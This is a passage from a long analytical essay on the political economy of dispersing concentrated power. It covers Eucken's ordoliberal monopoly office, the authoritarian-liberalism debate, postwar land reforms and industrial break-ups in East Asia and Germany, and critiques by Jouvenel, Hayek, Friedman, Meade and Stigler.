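A liability rule can disperse power without much help from officials. Eucken thought majority shareholders should be fully liable for their company's debts. Someone who wanted to buy up all his competitors would then take on all their risks, with his own fortune at stake, so he would think harder before doing it. Like Harrington's inheritance law, this rule works through ordinary courts and doesn't require an agency to decide which owners are too powerful.

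Monopoly control does require an agency. Eucken wanted an independent monopoly office that would break up avoidable monopolies and make the others behave "as if" they faced complete competition, meaning a market in which no firm can force its terms on anyone. In Ahlborn and Grave's account of his scheme, a monopolist would have to serve every customer and charge them all the same price. It could not sell below cost to ruin a rival or give customers loyalty rebates. The office would also set a price that balances supply and demand and just covers marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit.

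Suppose the three bakers merge and nobody else can open a bakery in the town. The new firm bakes 60 loaves a day and sells them at 14 pfennigs, which earns it 360 pfennigs above its costs. The office should set the price at 8 pfennigs, the cost of a loaf, at which the town buys 120 loaves. But only the firm knows this cost. If it can persuade the office that a loaf costs 11 pfennigs, it will sell 90 loaves and make 270 pfennigs a day. It therefore has good reason to hire accountants, and perhaps to offer the officials jobs. A railway adds another problem, because one more passenger costs it almost nothing, so a fare equal to marginal cost would never pay for the track.

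Eucken admitted that setting the price level was the hardest part. It also blurs his distinction between forms and process, since an office that fixes the price of bread is directing the process. The ordoliberals disagreed about how far supervision should extend. Leonhard Miksch, one of Eucken's students, wanted the state to supervise every industry with only a few large firms. Others thought this too great a burden for the state and relied on deterrence. In Eucken's example, the seven members of a dissolved cement cartel would not try to crush one another, because predatory tactics are illegal and the office would closely supervise any firm that won a monopoly fairly. That might work, but it also gives the best firm a reason to avoid outcompeting the rest.

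### Why private power endangers the state

Eucken accepted these difficulties because he expected monopolies to be rare once the constitutive principles were in force. He thought that if monopolies already controlled a large part of industry, attempts to supervise them would fail, not least for political reasons. The ordoliberals distinguished state power, the power of private firms over customers and workers, and the combined power of associations and the state. They considered state power the most dangerous. But those who hold private power tend to acquire political power, so a state that tolerates cartels is likely to lose control of its own agencies.

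A cartel already has an office, a budget and a few members who know each other, and each member can gain a great deal from one favourable regulation. Several hundred competing firms would each gain much less, and each would prefer that another firm did the lobbying. Luisita's workers had the same difficulty acting together, but here it benefits the public. An agency that faces only scattered firms is harder to capture and needs less power to deal with them.

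Dispersal didn't always have this effect. German farmers were numerous and mostly small, but they still organised well enough to get heavy protection. The ordoliberals' other safeguard was to have governments act as far as possible through general rules, so that ministers would have few favours to give particular groups, such as the steel lobby. Böhm called the alternative the "refeudalization of society", in which groups seek privileges from the state as nobles once sought them from a king.

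Someone still has to enact the rules and refuse the exceptions. Van Suntum and colleagues think Eucken never satisfactorily answered the question of who would do this. Interest groups strong enough to make the reform necessary may also be strong enough to stop it. West Germany did pass a general ban on cartels in 1957, which Böhm helped draft as a member of parliament, but the national industry federation fought it hard and obtained exemptions.

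### Henry Simons's programme

Henry Simons, an economist at the University of Chicago, had reached similar conclusions about the United States. His pamphlet *A Positive Program for Laissez Faire* (1934) calls monopoly the great enemy of democracy, and counts trade associations and labour unions as monopolies. Simons wanted to dismantle the giant corporations, limit how much property a corporation could own, and stop corporations from holding each other's shares. He also wanted to end the Supreme Court's exception for "reasonable" restraints of trade. Under his plan, the Federal Trade Commission, the agency responsible for keeping markets competitive, would become one of the most powerful parts of the government.

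Simons proposed public ownership for railways, utilities and any other industry that could not be made competitive. Eucken preferred to leave such firms in private hands, supervised by the monopoly office. Simons distrusted that arrangement because a regulated monopolist has a strong incentive to win over its regulator and, if it succeeds, may also gain legal protection from competitors. By this reasoning, a town might find it simpler to own the bakery if a private owner could make 270 pfennigs a day by misleading the office.

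But a state that owns the railways is employer, supplier and regulator at once, and passengers can't appeal to the government against the company when the two are the same. The anarchists had made much the same point about factories. How serious the danger is depends mostly on how many industries cannot be made competitive. Simons seems to have expected only a few, but if the state had needed to own half of industry, his programme for dispersing power would have looked a lot like socialism.

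Simons died in 1946. In April 1947, liberal economists met in Switzerland to found the Mont Pèlerin Society, and Aaron Director presented Simons's ideas there alongside a paper by Eucken. ProMarket calls the two papers "stunningly similar". Chicago economists later abandoned most of Simons's programme, which ended their agreement with Freiburg.

### The charge of authoritarian liberalism

Critics have long objected that the ordoliberals' strong state was undemocratic. The objection begins with Hermann Heller, a Social Democratic jurist, who was writing about the legal theorist Carl Schmitt rather than the ordoliberals. In July 1932 the conservative chancellor Franz von Papen removed the government of Prussia, Germany's largest state, by emergency decree. That November Schmitt praised this as a courageous use of state power in a speech on "the state and the economy" to an association of Rhineland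 and Westphalian industry, with 1,500 representatives of heavy industry present. Schmitt argued that a state that tries to run the economy is large but weak. He thought a strong state would draw a sharp line between itself and business while keeping control of the army, radio and cinema.

Heller's 1933 essay *Authoritarian Liberalism?* argues that this state is authoritarian towards citizens and liberal towards capital. Papen wanted to cut unemployment insurance and spending on elementary schools, but Heller presumed that the subsidies to large banks, industry and estates would continue. Papen's finance minister had said that nearly 90 percent of the German people lived on incomes averaging less than 1,500 marks a year for a family of four. Heller concluded that the German people would not put up with such a state for long if it ruled democratically, so its supporters needed to get rid of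 democracy.

Heller's essay names none of the ordoliberals, but later writers made the connection. Streeck (2015), in *Heller, Schmitt and the Euro*, sees close affinities between Schmitt's position and post-war ordoliberalism, with Rüstow as the link. Bonefeld goes further and considers ordoliberalism itself to be authoritarian liberalism. He disagrees with Streeck's view that this kind of state is weak in relation to the capitalist economy. He argues that the state acts constantly as "market police", Rüstow's phrase from 1942, and has to stay independent of voters to do so.

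Several texts support the charge. Rüstow used Schmitt's term "pluralism" for the division of the state among interest groups. In 1929 he had proposed a temporary dictatorship to overcome Germany's political fragmentation. He also claimed that the masses really wanted to be led by men of honest convictions. In a 1933 work, Alfred Müller-Armack, the economist who later popularised the term "social market economy", advocated "total mobilisation" (quoted in Bonefeld 2012, *Freedom and the Strong State*). Röpke wrote that democracy needed limits and safeguards to stop it from devouring liberalism, and he called for a "revolt of the elite" against the revolt of the masses.

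Defenders reply that critics have misread the word "strong". Viktor Vanberg, an economist in the Freiburg tradition, says it was shorthand for "a state that is constrained by a political constitution" and so cannot hand out privileges to special interests. Köhler and Nientiedt (2023), in *Was Walter Eucken a proponent of authoritarian liberalism?*, defend Eucken in particular. They accept that he and Schmitt described Weimar in similar terms but find that the two men proposed different remedies. They trace Eucken's worries about democracy to interest groups and the tyranny of the majority, and note that his 1932 essay cites Tocqueville. His 1928 letters to Rüstow show that he preferred reforming the system of representation to a dictatorship. Nientiedt and Köhler (2016) had argued earlier, in *Liberalism and democracy*, that he objected to how democratic institutions worked and not to the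 democratic ideal.

Vanberg's definition fits Eucken's 1940s writings quite well, because the eleven principles mostly restrict what a government may do and the monopoly office is supposed to apply known rules. It fits Rüstow's 1932 speech badly, because the passages Bonefeld quotes place the state above the interest groups without explaining who could remove or overrule it. No definition of "strong" would make Müller-Armack's 1933 text defensible, since it made a national myth of the unity between movement and leader.

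Rüstow's dictatorship is a less clear case than the word suggests. He called the plan "dictatorship within the limits of democracy" and meant it to be temporary, but so did the Romans who appointed the decemvirs. Heller himself accepted that an emergency may require an elected dictator whom the people can recall, and he attacked Schmitt for making the emergency permanent. By Heller's standard, much depends on whether anybody could have ended Rüstow's dictatorship against the dictator's will.

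Eucken in 1932 falls in between. He was hostile to mass politics but proposed no dictator. *Redeeming the State*, a student essay that draws on the historian Uwe Dathe, reports that he belonged to the nationalist DNVP until 1920 and sympathised with it until 1925. According to the essay, he left because of the party's economic policies, not its hostility to democracy. The source is weak, and his party at 29 doesn't settle what he thought at 41, but this history makes it harder to present him as a democrat who only disliked lobbying. Against that, he took part in resistance circles that planned for the period after Hitler, and the Nazi authorities arrested him in 1944.

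Schmitt and the ordoliberals also differed greatly on how the state should treat business. Schmitt promised heavy industry, the home of Germany's strongest cartels, that the state would leave it alone. Eucken and Böhm wanted to abolish those cartels. This brings the ordoliberals closer to Heller, who thought that no European state would be strong unless it was strong against banks, industry and agriculture. But Heller expected a democratic majority to provide that strength through socialism, while the ordoliberals feared that the majority would use it to demand privileges of its own.

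Even on the friendlier reading, an economic constitution limits the government only if somebody can enforce it. If voters can easily change it, so can the interest groups that influence them. Making it harder to change binds the public as well as the lobbyists, and gives a great deal of power to whoever interprets it. Köhler and Nientiedt acknowledge that Eucken said less than later writers about people choosing their own constitutional rules. Montesquieu would still have asked which other body could stop a monopoly office that was independent of interest groups.

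A state that stands above interest groups does not necessarily prefer competition either. The Nazi government destroyed the parties and unions that Rüstow had complained about, and it depended on lobbies far less than any Weimar cabinet had. In July 1933 it passed a law allowing it to force firms into cartels, and it took control of existing ones.

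## Land reform and industrial break-ups after 1945

In the decade after the Second World War, governments in East Asia took millions of hectares from landlords and gave the land to the people who farmed it. In the same years, occupying armies set out to break up the largest companies in Japan and Germany. These are probably the best available tests of the two claims, because they happened close together and long enough ago for us to see whether the results lasted.

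The table compares the four main land reforms. The tenancy rates come from *Land Reform in Korea* (Park 2013), a study favorable to land reform that was written for the South Korean government. The Chinese entry relies on official figures and is rougher.

| Reform | Enforcer | Tenanted share of farmland, before and after | What landlords received | Who governed ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
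| Japan, 1946–50 | American-led occupation, through the Japanese government | 46%, then 13% | Cash or 30-year bonds | Elected conservatives; the occupation ended in 1952 |
| South Korea, 1948–51 | American military government, then President Syngman Rhee | 65%, then 8% | Five-year bonds valued in rice | Rhee until April 1960, then an elected government, then a military junta |
| Taiwan, 1949–53 | Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalist party | 44%, then 17% | Ten-year crop bonds and shares in state companies | The same party, under martial law |
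| China, 1950–53 | The Communist Party | About two-fifths of farmland changed hands | Nothing | The same party, which had collectivised the land |

### Japan, South Korea and Taiwan

Japan's own government passed the first reform, a mild one, in December 1945 because it feared food riots and communism. Many landlords responded by taking fields back from their tenants, and Park counts about 27,000 disputes over such land in the first year after the war. The occupation then demanded a stronger law, which passed in October 1946. According to the Ministry of Agriculture, Forestry and Fisheries' *Japan's post-war agricultural land reform and subsequent agricultural land system*, the state bought all the tenanted land of absentee owners. From landlords who lived in the village, it bought any tenanted land above about one hectare and any land of their own above about three. It sold 1.74 million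 hectares to 4.75 million tenants.

Local committees drew up the plans for buying and selling land, because neighbours knew who farmed each field and a ministry in Tokyo could not. Each committee had five tenants, three landlords and two owner-farmers, so the landlords could not block a plan by themselves. The state could therefore carry out the reform without a large new bureaucracy in the villages.

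The price did most of the damage to the landlords. The official formula estimated what an average paddy field earned for its owner in a year, after the farmer's costs and a small profit. The result was 27.88 yen per tan, which is about a tenth of a hectare. Dividing this by the 3.68 percent yield on government bonds gives the value of the land:

27.88 ÷ 0.0368 ≈ 757.60 yen

The legal maximum price for a field was forty times its official rental value. That multiple was based on the rice price of late 1945, and the maximum stayed the same while other prices soared. Kitamura (2022), in *Tillers of Prosperity*, puts the average payment for paddy at about 980 yen per tan, including a supplement. At that rate, a landlord who lost three hectares would have received about 29,400 yen, less than a third of an industrial worker's annual pay in 1950. Inflation destroyed most of the value of the landlords'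 official compensation. Tenants could take thirty years to pay for their land, but most finished within a year or two.

Landlords could at least challenge the reform in court. Lambert (1947), an Associated Press correspondent, reported that "numerous" landlords were suing over whether it was constitutional. In December 1953, after the occupation had ended, the Supreme Court of Japan rejected one landlord's claim that the price for the land was not the "just compensation" the new constitution guaranteed. The majority held that compensation had to be reasonable but did not have to match the market price. Four justices dissented. Two of them, Inoue and Iwamatsu, thought the purchases had taken effect outside the constitution, on the orders of the occupation. They warned that approving such purchases under the constitution would let later legislatures repeat them.

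That is a version of the second claim, that a state that uses such powers against landlords will later use them against others. In this case it didn't happen, and no Japanese government has since tried to seize private property on that scale. Still, the courts gave landlords little protection. The law gave them one month to sue, and on the majority's reading a judge could raise a price only to the legal maximum.

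In 1952, the Japanese parliament passed a law that strictly regulated sales of farmland to freeze the new distribution. Many Western observers had expected the landlords to return once the troops had gone. The Japanese state now enforced the reform in place of the occupation, with the support of several million new owners. Takeuchi (1961), in *Agricultural Problems of Japan*, describes these owners as "extremely owner-minded and politically conservative". Kawagoe, in *Agricultural land reform in postwar Japan*, likewise concludes that the reform destroyed the landlord class and turned the countryside into a base for the ruling conservatives.

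Harrington had hoped for similar loyalty from the small farmers of Marpesia. But a Japanese farmer voted in secret, and officials could not take his land away over his vote. The conservatives had to keep buying his support, notably with a high price for rice. They governed almost without interruption from 1955 to 1993, but then lost an election and left office.

The South Korean state handled less of the land transfer directly. Tenants farmed about 1.45 million hectares when Japanese rule ended in 1945. By Park's figures, landlords sold nearly half of this land directly to farmers before the reform reached it. The government distributed another 302,000 hectares of Korean landlords' land and 273,000 hectares that Japanese owners had left behind. The landlords sold early, often at bargain prices, because they expected worse terms later. This suggests that a state may not need to seize much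 property if owners expect it to.

The new Korean owners paid the state 30 percent of their crop for five years. *Land Reform, Agricultural Productivity, and Human Capital Accumulation* (Kim and Lee, 2025) explains that they could not sell or mortgage the land until they had finished paying. Many smallholders owed 45 percent of their harvest, including taxes, and about nine in ten farm households were in debt. By late 1959, only 650,000 of the 1.55 million recipient households had registered their titles. Officials estimated that the plots of another 450,000 had already been transferred informally.

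Tenants made up only 6.8 percent of farm households in 1960, down from 50.2 percent in 1945, so most of the sellers must have sold to other small farmers rather than to new landlords. The law still capped holdings at about three hectares and banned tenancy. Part-tenancy spread later, and by 1980 nearly 40 percent of farm households rented some of their land.

Economists disagree about whether the reform made Korean farms more productive. Kim and Lee find that rice yields later grew by about five points more in counties where the pre-war tenancy rate was ten percentage points higher. They think tenants had worked less hard because landlords took half the crop. Park finds no clear gain in national output and points out that landlords had paid for seed and fertiliser, which the new owners often couldn't afford. These findings are compatible, since war and a shortage of capital could have hidden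 the gain from better incentives.

The same government was meanwhile concentrating industry. Landlords had received bonds that the state paid late, and many sold them at a heavy discount. Buyers of the bonds could use them to pay for factories that Japanese owners had abandoned, and land bonds covered about 43 percent of the price of the companies the state sold. According to Park, Rhee's government sold these properties below market value to politically connected buyers, who passed part of the gain to the ruling party. Some of these buyers founded chaebol, the family conglomerates that later dominated South Korean industry.

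Rhee also gained politically from the land reform, because the landlords' party was among his main opponents. He stayed in office until protests over a rigged election forced him out in April 1960. This supports the second claim only moderately. Rhee governed through a police force that dated from Japanese rule and an army that the Korean War had enlarged, and he would have had both without the land reform.

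Taiwan's Nationalists had even less reason to spare the landlords. They had arrived from mainland China after losing a civil war, and their officials owned almost no land on the island. They first cut rents from about half the crop to 37.5 percent and then sold public land. In 1953 they limited landlords to three hectares of rented-out land and bought the rest for two and a half times its annual crop. About 195,000 households bought land in this last stage. The party had never managed a comparable reform on the mainland, where many of its supporters were landlords.

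The Philippines had the same American sponsor, but landlords controlled its government. In 1952 Robert Hardie, an American official, proposed a reform covering 70 percent of the country's land. President Elpidio Quirino called Hardie's report a national insult. Washington then lost interest because anti-communists in the United States had begun to treat American land reformers as dangerous radicals. Five years after Hardie's proposal, the Cojuangco family bought Hacienda Luisita. The contrast supports the first claim, but it suggests that the Philippine government lacked independence from landowners more than it lacked the capacity to act.

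### Land given and taken back in China

China's Communist Party carried out the largest of these reforms. A law of June 1950 confiscated landlords' fields without compensation, along with land belonging to temples, ancestral halls and churches. Party work teams went into villages, sorted every family into a class, and organised meetings at which peasants denounced their landlords. By official figures, about 300 million peasants had received some 47 million hectares by early 1953. Estimates of the number killed range from several hundred thousand to more than two million.

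The law promised the new owners deeds and the freedom to sell or rent out their land. In late 1953, however, the state made itself the only legal buyer of their grain and set the prices. In July 1955, when about one household in seven belonged to a cooperative, Mao Zedong demanded faster progress towards collective farming. By the end of 1956 almost all households belonged to one, and nearly nine in ten were in "advanced" collectives, which paid members for their labour but not for the land they had brought in.

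Collectivization in China concentrated the power that land reform had dispersed. After five years of independence from their landlords, peasants depended on the collective for their income and food. In 1958 the Communist Party merged the collectives into far larger communes, whose officials reported harvests that did not exist and handed over grain that the villagers needed. Tens of millions of people died in the famine that followed.

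The land reform had made collectivisation easier. It gave the party a branch or a group of activists in nearly every village and a record of what each family owned. It also removed the landlords, lineages and temples that might have organised resistance. By Tocqueville's account, the French crown had in much the same way made it easier for its successors to concentrate power.

The Chinese peasants who accepted land in 1950 had no way to hold the Communist Party to its promises. The party had always intended to collectivise farming, so its record may not show what happens when other strong states redistribute land. But a government can change its aims after it acquires the means of enforcement, so citizens who depend on its intentions are in a weak position even when those intentions are good.

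### Why autocrats redistribute land

In *Autocracy and Redistribution* (2015), the political scientist Michael Albertus finds that democracies redistribute less land than dictatorships. Aristotle thought democracies would redistribute more because the poor outnumber the rich, and many modern theorists have agreed. Albertus's main data cover expropriation and redistribution in Latin America between 1930 and 2008. *On the Political Economy of Land Reform* (Davies, Mehlum and colleagues, 2022) cites his estimate that governments there redistributed 128 million hectares over that period, more often under dictatorship than under democracy.

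Albertus expects redistribution only when the ruling elite is separate from the landed elite and institutions such as legislatures and courts do little to constrain the ruler. *A Cross-National Analysis of Land Reform in Latin America* (Albertus 2015) tests these conditions statistically across countries, along with the effect of pressure from the rural population. His earlier dissertation, *Political regimes and redistribution*, reports that large-scale redistribution is harder where institutional constraints are higher, so Montesquieu's checks would also make it harder.

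On this account, an autocrat breaks up estates mainly to destroy people who could remove him. Doing so also shows his supporters that he has broken irreversibly with the old elite. In Peru, the military government that took power in 1968 had carried out about fifteen thousand expropriations by 1980. These ruined the old landed families, and Albertus finds that the government gave the land to relatively well-off rural workers, who would have been best able to organise against it.

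In *Property Without Rights* (2021), Albertus finds that governments have rarely given the recipients of land complete property rights, and he argues that authoritarian governments withhold these rights deliberately. In Mexico, for example, the party that ruled from 1929 to 2000 distributed much of the country's land as *ejidos*, communal holdings whose members could not legally sell, rent out or mortgage their plots until a reform in 1992. Members needed a state bank for credit and officials to settle their boundaries, so opposing the party was risky. Albertus finds that full rights usually come later, after democratisation or under foreign pressure.

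These findings are important evidence for the second claim, but they depend on difficult judgments. A researcher has to decide from written histories whether a country's rulers had split from its landowners. In hindsight, a ruler who has just expropriated the landowners tends to look like someone who had already broken with them. Albertus discusses both the coding and reverse causation in his book, but a bias in the histories themselves would be hard to correct with statistics.

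Democracies may also look worse at redistribution than they are because landowners helped to overthrow the ones that redistributed. Elected governments carried out large reforms in Guatemala and Chile, but the rulers who took power in the coups of 1954 and 1973 returned much of the land. Much of Latin America was under military rule in the 1960s and 1970s, when land reform was most fashionable, and later elected governments had fewer big estates left to divide. Counting hectares also gives dry pasture the same weight as irrigated cropland and leaves out the taxes and pensions through which democracies do most of their redistributing.

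Governments may fail to issue titles because the work is expensive and slow, not because they want to keep farmers dependent. South Korea had to survey about two million plots, most of them during or just after a war, and some farmers avoided registration because of the fees. The government passed special laws in the 1960s to help farmers register, which suggests that it was not delaying titles to keep them dependent. Mexico withheld titles for forty years after its surveyors could have finished, which is much better evidence of intent.

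### What protected the new owners

Formal title doesn't separate the East Asian cases very well. Chinese peasants had deeds but lost their land within a few years. Korean farmers kept theirs, though many waited a decade for registration, and Japanese owners needed official permission to sell. Limits on sales can even help keep land dispersed, as Harrington intended. The right to security against the state matters more for independence, meaning that no official can take a plot back, or threaten to, because of how its owner votes.

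Farmers also kept their land where the enforcer stayed, so whether it left explains less than one might expect. The Americans left Japan and could not turn the land committees into a permanent hold over the villages. The Nationalists stayed in Taiwan and kept martial law until 1987, but they left the farmers their land. The Nationalists had just lost a war to a party with peasant support, and they relied on American aid. An autocrat who needs farmers' support has a reason to respect their property, though they can't be sure that he will always need it.

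Courts fit the pattern somewhat better. Japanese landlords lost their cases, but they got a hearing and a published dissent. In South Korea, Park reports that courts went on recognising claims to distributed land after the government had tried to close the programme, and that the disputes ended only with a law in 1968. No Chinese court could have stopped collectivisation. Taiwan fits less well, because its farmers kept their land even though courts couldn't seriously restrain the ruling party. The three places where dispersal lasted also had American support and a communist rival nearby, so these four cases can't show how much courts contributed by themselves.

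### The zaibatsu and IG Farben

The departure of the occupation authorities made more difference in industry than in land reform. Japan's zaibatsu were groups of banks, mines, trading houses and factories under family holding companies. The four largest, Mitsui, Mitsubishi, Sumitomo and Yasuda, controlled about a quarter of the country's business capital at the end of the war. From 1946 a Japanese commission working under occupation orders took over the families' shares and sold them, often to employees. The families received bonds that they could not sell for ten years, and inflation destroyed most of their value. By 1949 individuals owned nearly 70 percent of listed shares.

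A law of December 1947 also allowed the commission to split up operating companies, and it soon listed 325 candidates. By then American officials were less worried about Japanese monopolies than about communism and the cost of supporting a ruined Japan. Historians call the resulting change of policy the "reverse course". The commission eventually ordered changes at only 18 companies, and it did not break up the large banks.

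Much of the old structure then came back. Small shareholders sold out, and companies that had belonged to the same zaibatsu bought one another's shares, with their bank at the centre. In 1953 the Japanese parliament relaxed the occupation's antimonopoly law to allow more of these shareholdings and some cartels. The occupation had broken Mitsubishi's trading company into more than a hundred firms in 1947, but the main successors had merged again by 1954. But the zaibatsu families did not regain control, and the new groups were looser than the old ones and often competed hard with each other.

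This is roughly what the first claim predicts when an enforcer loses interest. A dispersal seems more likely to last if it creates a large group of people who would fight to keep it, which may explain why Japanese land stayed dispersed when Japanese industry did not. A farmer who lost his plot would have lost his living, and there were millions of farmers with votes. Someone who owned a few shares in a steel company could sell them at a profit and had little reason to care if it merged with a rival.

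IG Farben, Germany's and Europe's largest chemical company, allows an unusual comparison because its plants lay in zones controlled by different occupying powers. It had used slave labour at a plant beside Auschwitz. The Allies confiscated the company in 1945. In the western zones, they took until the early 1950s to divide it, mainly into BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, and shareholders received stock in the successors. In the Soviet zone, its plants went first to Soviet state companies and later to the East German state.

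Both approaches ended IG Farben's private power. In the West, a chemist who disliked Bayer could apply to Hoechst, and neither company ran the police. In the East, the government owned the works and also ran the police, which was the danger the anarchists had seen in state ownership. But by the 1970s each of the three main western successors was larger than IG Farben had been. Germany's three biggest commercial banks, which the Allies had divided into regional companies, had reunited by 1958.

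### West Germany's competition law

American and British occupation laws banned cartels in their zones from 1947, but West Germany needed its own law for the ban to outlast the occupation. According to Ordnungspolitisches Portal's *Fathers of Ordnungspolitik*, Franz Böhm briefly advised the American headquarters on breaking up cartels in 1945 and later worked with an expert commission on a new law. He helped write a 1949 draft that would have banned cartels outright and let an independent office break up dominant companies.

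A weaker version took eight more years to pass. The economics minister, Ludwig Erhard, championed the bill and defended it in parliament in March 1955. Böhm supported it against strong opposition within his own party, the governing Christian Democrats. The law of July 1957 banned cartels in general but allowed exceptions, such as for industries in a slump, and it largely exempted farming, banking and transport. It gave the new Federal Cartel Office no power to break up companies, and the office could not block mergers until 1973.

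These concessions show how much influence industry still had over the state that was supposed to discipline it. Without the earlier Allied laws, the industry federation would have been fighting to prevent a new rule rather than change an existing one, and the ban might not have passed. As with the land reforms in Japan and South Korea, foreign powers overcame domestic opposition that might have defeated the country's own reformers.

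The Cartel Office, which enforced the ban, was much weaker than the occupiers had been, and firms could challenge its decisions in court. It kept enforcing the law after Erhard had to resign as chancellor in 1966 and a Social Democrat took over the economics ministry.

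## The objection that the remedy enlarges the state, 1945 to today

West Germany's Cartel Office and China's rural communes both grew out of campaigns against concentrated private power. Critics of such campaigns think they usually produce something closer to the commune than to the Cartel Office. *An Austrian School View on Eucken's Ordoliberalism* (Reimers, 2020) describes a common suspicion among free-market economists that the state's remedy is often worse than the problem it is meant to fix. But the economists it discusses disagree about what follows from this. Eucken wanted a slim but strong state, while Hans-Hermann Hoppe wants no state.

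The objection combines several arguments about how an enforcer gains power. Rulers may inherit the authority of the masters they remove, or become the only employer their critics can work for. Industries may take over the agencies meant to regulate them. Because people keep trading after a reform, officials may have to keep interfering to preserve its results.

### Rulers who inherit the masters' power

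Every government needs soldiers and money, and clan chiefs, barons or employers often control both. In *On Power* (1945), the French political writer Bertrand de Jouvenel argues that rulers of every political belief therefore attack such people. The common people help because they are glad to see the local master fall and because the ablest of them get jobs in the new administration. They notice only later that one general master has replaced many private ones. Jouvenel called this rule by officials a "statocracy".

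His main example is the French monarchy. Kings founded towns at the edges of baronial estates to draw off the best workers, and they filled their courts with humbly born lawyers, who set themselves up as judges between lords and their tenants. Some of the damage to the nobles was accidental. To pay for wars, the kings kept raising the price they offered for silver, and over four centuries the silver content of the pound fell to an eighteenth of its original level. Peasants owed their lords fixed sums, so each devaluation shifted wealth from the lords to the peasants. The royal courts stopped the lords from raising the dues, and the king's taxes took much of the peasants' gain. Inflation ruined Japan's landlords in a similar way after 1945.

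Jouvenel thought the same process was still going on. He cited Theodore Roosevelt's attack on the financial trusts and compared the nationalisation of railways and electricity to Henry VIII's seizure of the monasteries. Like Mann after him, he expected that officials would eventually turn their positions into private property, which would give the next strong ruler something to attack.

The pattern is real, and Albertus's evidence that autocrats withhold full title from the farmers they give land to fits it well. But Jouvenel presents it as a law of nature and protects it from counterexamples. When a state is lenient with financiers, he says it has turned its back on itself, so a restrained state can't count against him. At least half of the book is about the rise of the French state, as Law & Liberty's *Restraining Leviathan* notes, and other countries may have been different. The break-up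 of Standard Oil fits the pattern poorly, because the American government ended the company's control of the oil business without acquiring any refineries or the right to set the price of kerosene. French peasants were in a worse position because the king's agent took over governing them from the lord.

The philosopher Philip Pettit has probably given the best general reply. In *Republicanism* (1997) he defines freedom as the absence of domination. One person dominates another if he can interfere in the other's choices without having to take account of the other's interests. He need not ever do so, which is why a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Pettit holds that a free society needs remedies for domination both by private persons, which he calls *dominium*, and by the state, which he calls *imperium*. He relies on the state to protect and support the weaker party against private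 domination, and on the rule of law, divided powers and ways for ordinary people to contest decisions to prevent domination by the state. On this view, a tax inspector who has to follow the law interferes with people but doesn't dominate them.

If Pettit is right, people who escape a lord just change masters if the new official answers only to the king, but not if they can appeal against his decisions and help to dismiss his superiors. But this requires the public to have real control of the state. It also doesn't help much in a place like Maguindanao, where the only force able to remove the ruling clan may be an army that the public can't control either.

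Jouvenel doubted that anyone could say exactly whether workers are better off under a state or under independent masters. He thought it depended mostly on how fiercely the masters were competing. Families in the Lancashire cotton trade suffered when their employers were fighting for the world market, and states demand most from their citizens in wartime. This should caution anyone who, like Böhm, expects competition to protect people from power. Competition for customers protects customers, but it helps workers only if employers also have to compete for workers.

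### Private wealth as a shelter for dissent

Friedrich Hayek, an Austrian-born economist, argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that whoever controls the economy controls the means to everything else people want, including political change. He quoted Leon Trotsky, a founder of the Soviet state, who wrote in exile that opposition means slow starvation in a country where the state is the only employer. Hayek thought private property protected even people who owned none, because no single owner had complete power over anybody as long as many independent owners controlled the means of production.

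In *Capitalism and Freedom*, an essay first published in 1961, the Chicago economist Milton Friedman (1981) asks how a socialist society could let its citizens campaign for capitalism, even if its leaders sincerely wanted to. The campaigners would depend on the state for their income, and they would also need halls, paper and printing, so the government would have to finance its own opposition. In a capitalist country, a socialist only has to persuade a few rich people to support him. Friedman also speculates that the amount of political power is more or less fixed, because a country can have only one president. The number of millionaires can grow, so economic power should be easier to disperse.

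The case of Hacienda Luisita supports this argument. If Marcos had carried out the 1985 judgment, one of the richest families in the opposition would have lost its estate a few weeks before an election.

Friedman says that in every society he knows of with a large measure of political freedom, private enterprise organised most of the economy. He doesn't claim that private enterprise is enough to make a society free, and he cites Fascist Italy and tsarist Russia as unfree societies that had it. One of his examples counts against the gloomier readings of Hayek. After the war, Britain's Labour government issued an order giving itself control over which jobs people could take. It hardly enforced the order and then repealed it because of popular objections, so the public gave up part of the economic plan and kept its freedom.

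The argument is strong against governments that keep the property they confiscate, as China's did. Hayek trusted private property because many independent people hold it, so the argument is much weaker against governments that distribute what they confiscate. At Luisita, one family held the land, and a farm worker who spoke up had little more choice of employer than the dissident Trotsky described, who could work only for the state.

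Friedman's 1962 book *Capitalism and Freedom* discusses the Hollywood blacklist, under which film studios refused to hire suspected communists. He emphasises that some blacklisted writers kept selling scripts under false names because producers wanted good scripts. One of them won an Oscar under a false name in 1957. But private companies ran the blacklist, under pressure from Congress, and it worked as well as it did because there were few enough major studios to agree on it.

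The British economist James Meade concluded that many more people should own capital. His *Efficiency, Equality and the Ownership of Property* (1964) expects automation to increase the share of income that goes to owners, a fear that has returned in proposals to spread the ownership of AI capital. Meade called his preferred system a property-owning democracy. He wanted to tax inheritances according to how much each heir receives instead of how much the dead person leaves. Suppose each person can inherit £500,000 tax-free over a lifetime and pays 80 percent on anything above that. If a man leaves £10 million to his only son, the tax is:

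0.8 × (£10,000,000 − £500,000) = £7,600,000

If an owner divides £10 million equally among twenty people, each gets £500,000 and the tax is zero. The tax disperses property most when it raises no money, so the government gains little from it. Like Harrington's inheritance law, it also lets the owner choose who receives the property.

Twenty modest fortunes may not protect dissent as well as one large one. A newspaper that annoys the president may need an owner who can lose money for years, and people with £500,000 tend to be careful with it. They can pool their money, as members of unions and churches do, but then they have to agree on how to use it. But a large fortune protects only the causes its owner likes, and Friedman's socialist would struggle to find a backer if none of the rich were eccentric. Meade's later plans carried a different risk, because they gave the state a large share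 of the country's capital to fund a dividend for every citizen. Meade didn't want the government to manage the companies, but a future government might do so anyway.

### Regulators and the industries they regulate

The economist George Stigler doubted that an enforcer would stay in control of the firms it was supposed to discipline. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), he argues that industries generally acquire their regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Governments have a power to coerce that even the largest company lacks, and companies would like to use it. They may seek subsidies, barriers to new competitors, restrictions on substitute products, or officially fixed prices.

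Stigler explains why an industry often prefers rules to cash. By his figures, quotas on oil imports cost American consumers $5 billion a year in higher prices, although $2.5 billion in cash would have been equally attractive to the industry. But the refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refinery. An industry therefore gains more from rules that keep rivals out, and Stigler found agencies diligently keeping them out. The Civil Aeronautics Board had not let in a single new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Truckers filed more than 5,000 applications a year for interstate licences, yet the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they hauled grew immensely.

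The public puts up with this because each consumer loses too little to make organising worthwhile, while a few producers each gain a lot. ProMarket (2021) traces this step in Stigler's argument to the economist Mancur Olson. Eucken's circle had reasoned similarly about cartels.

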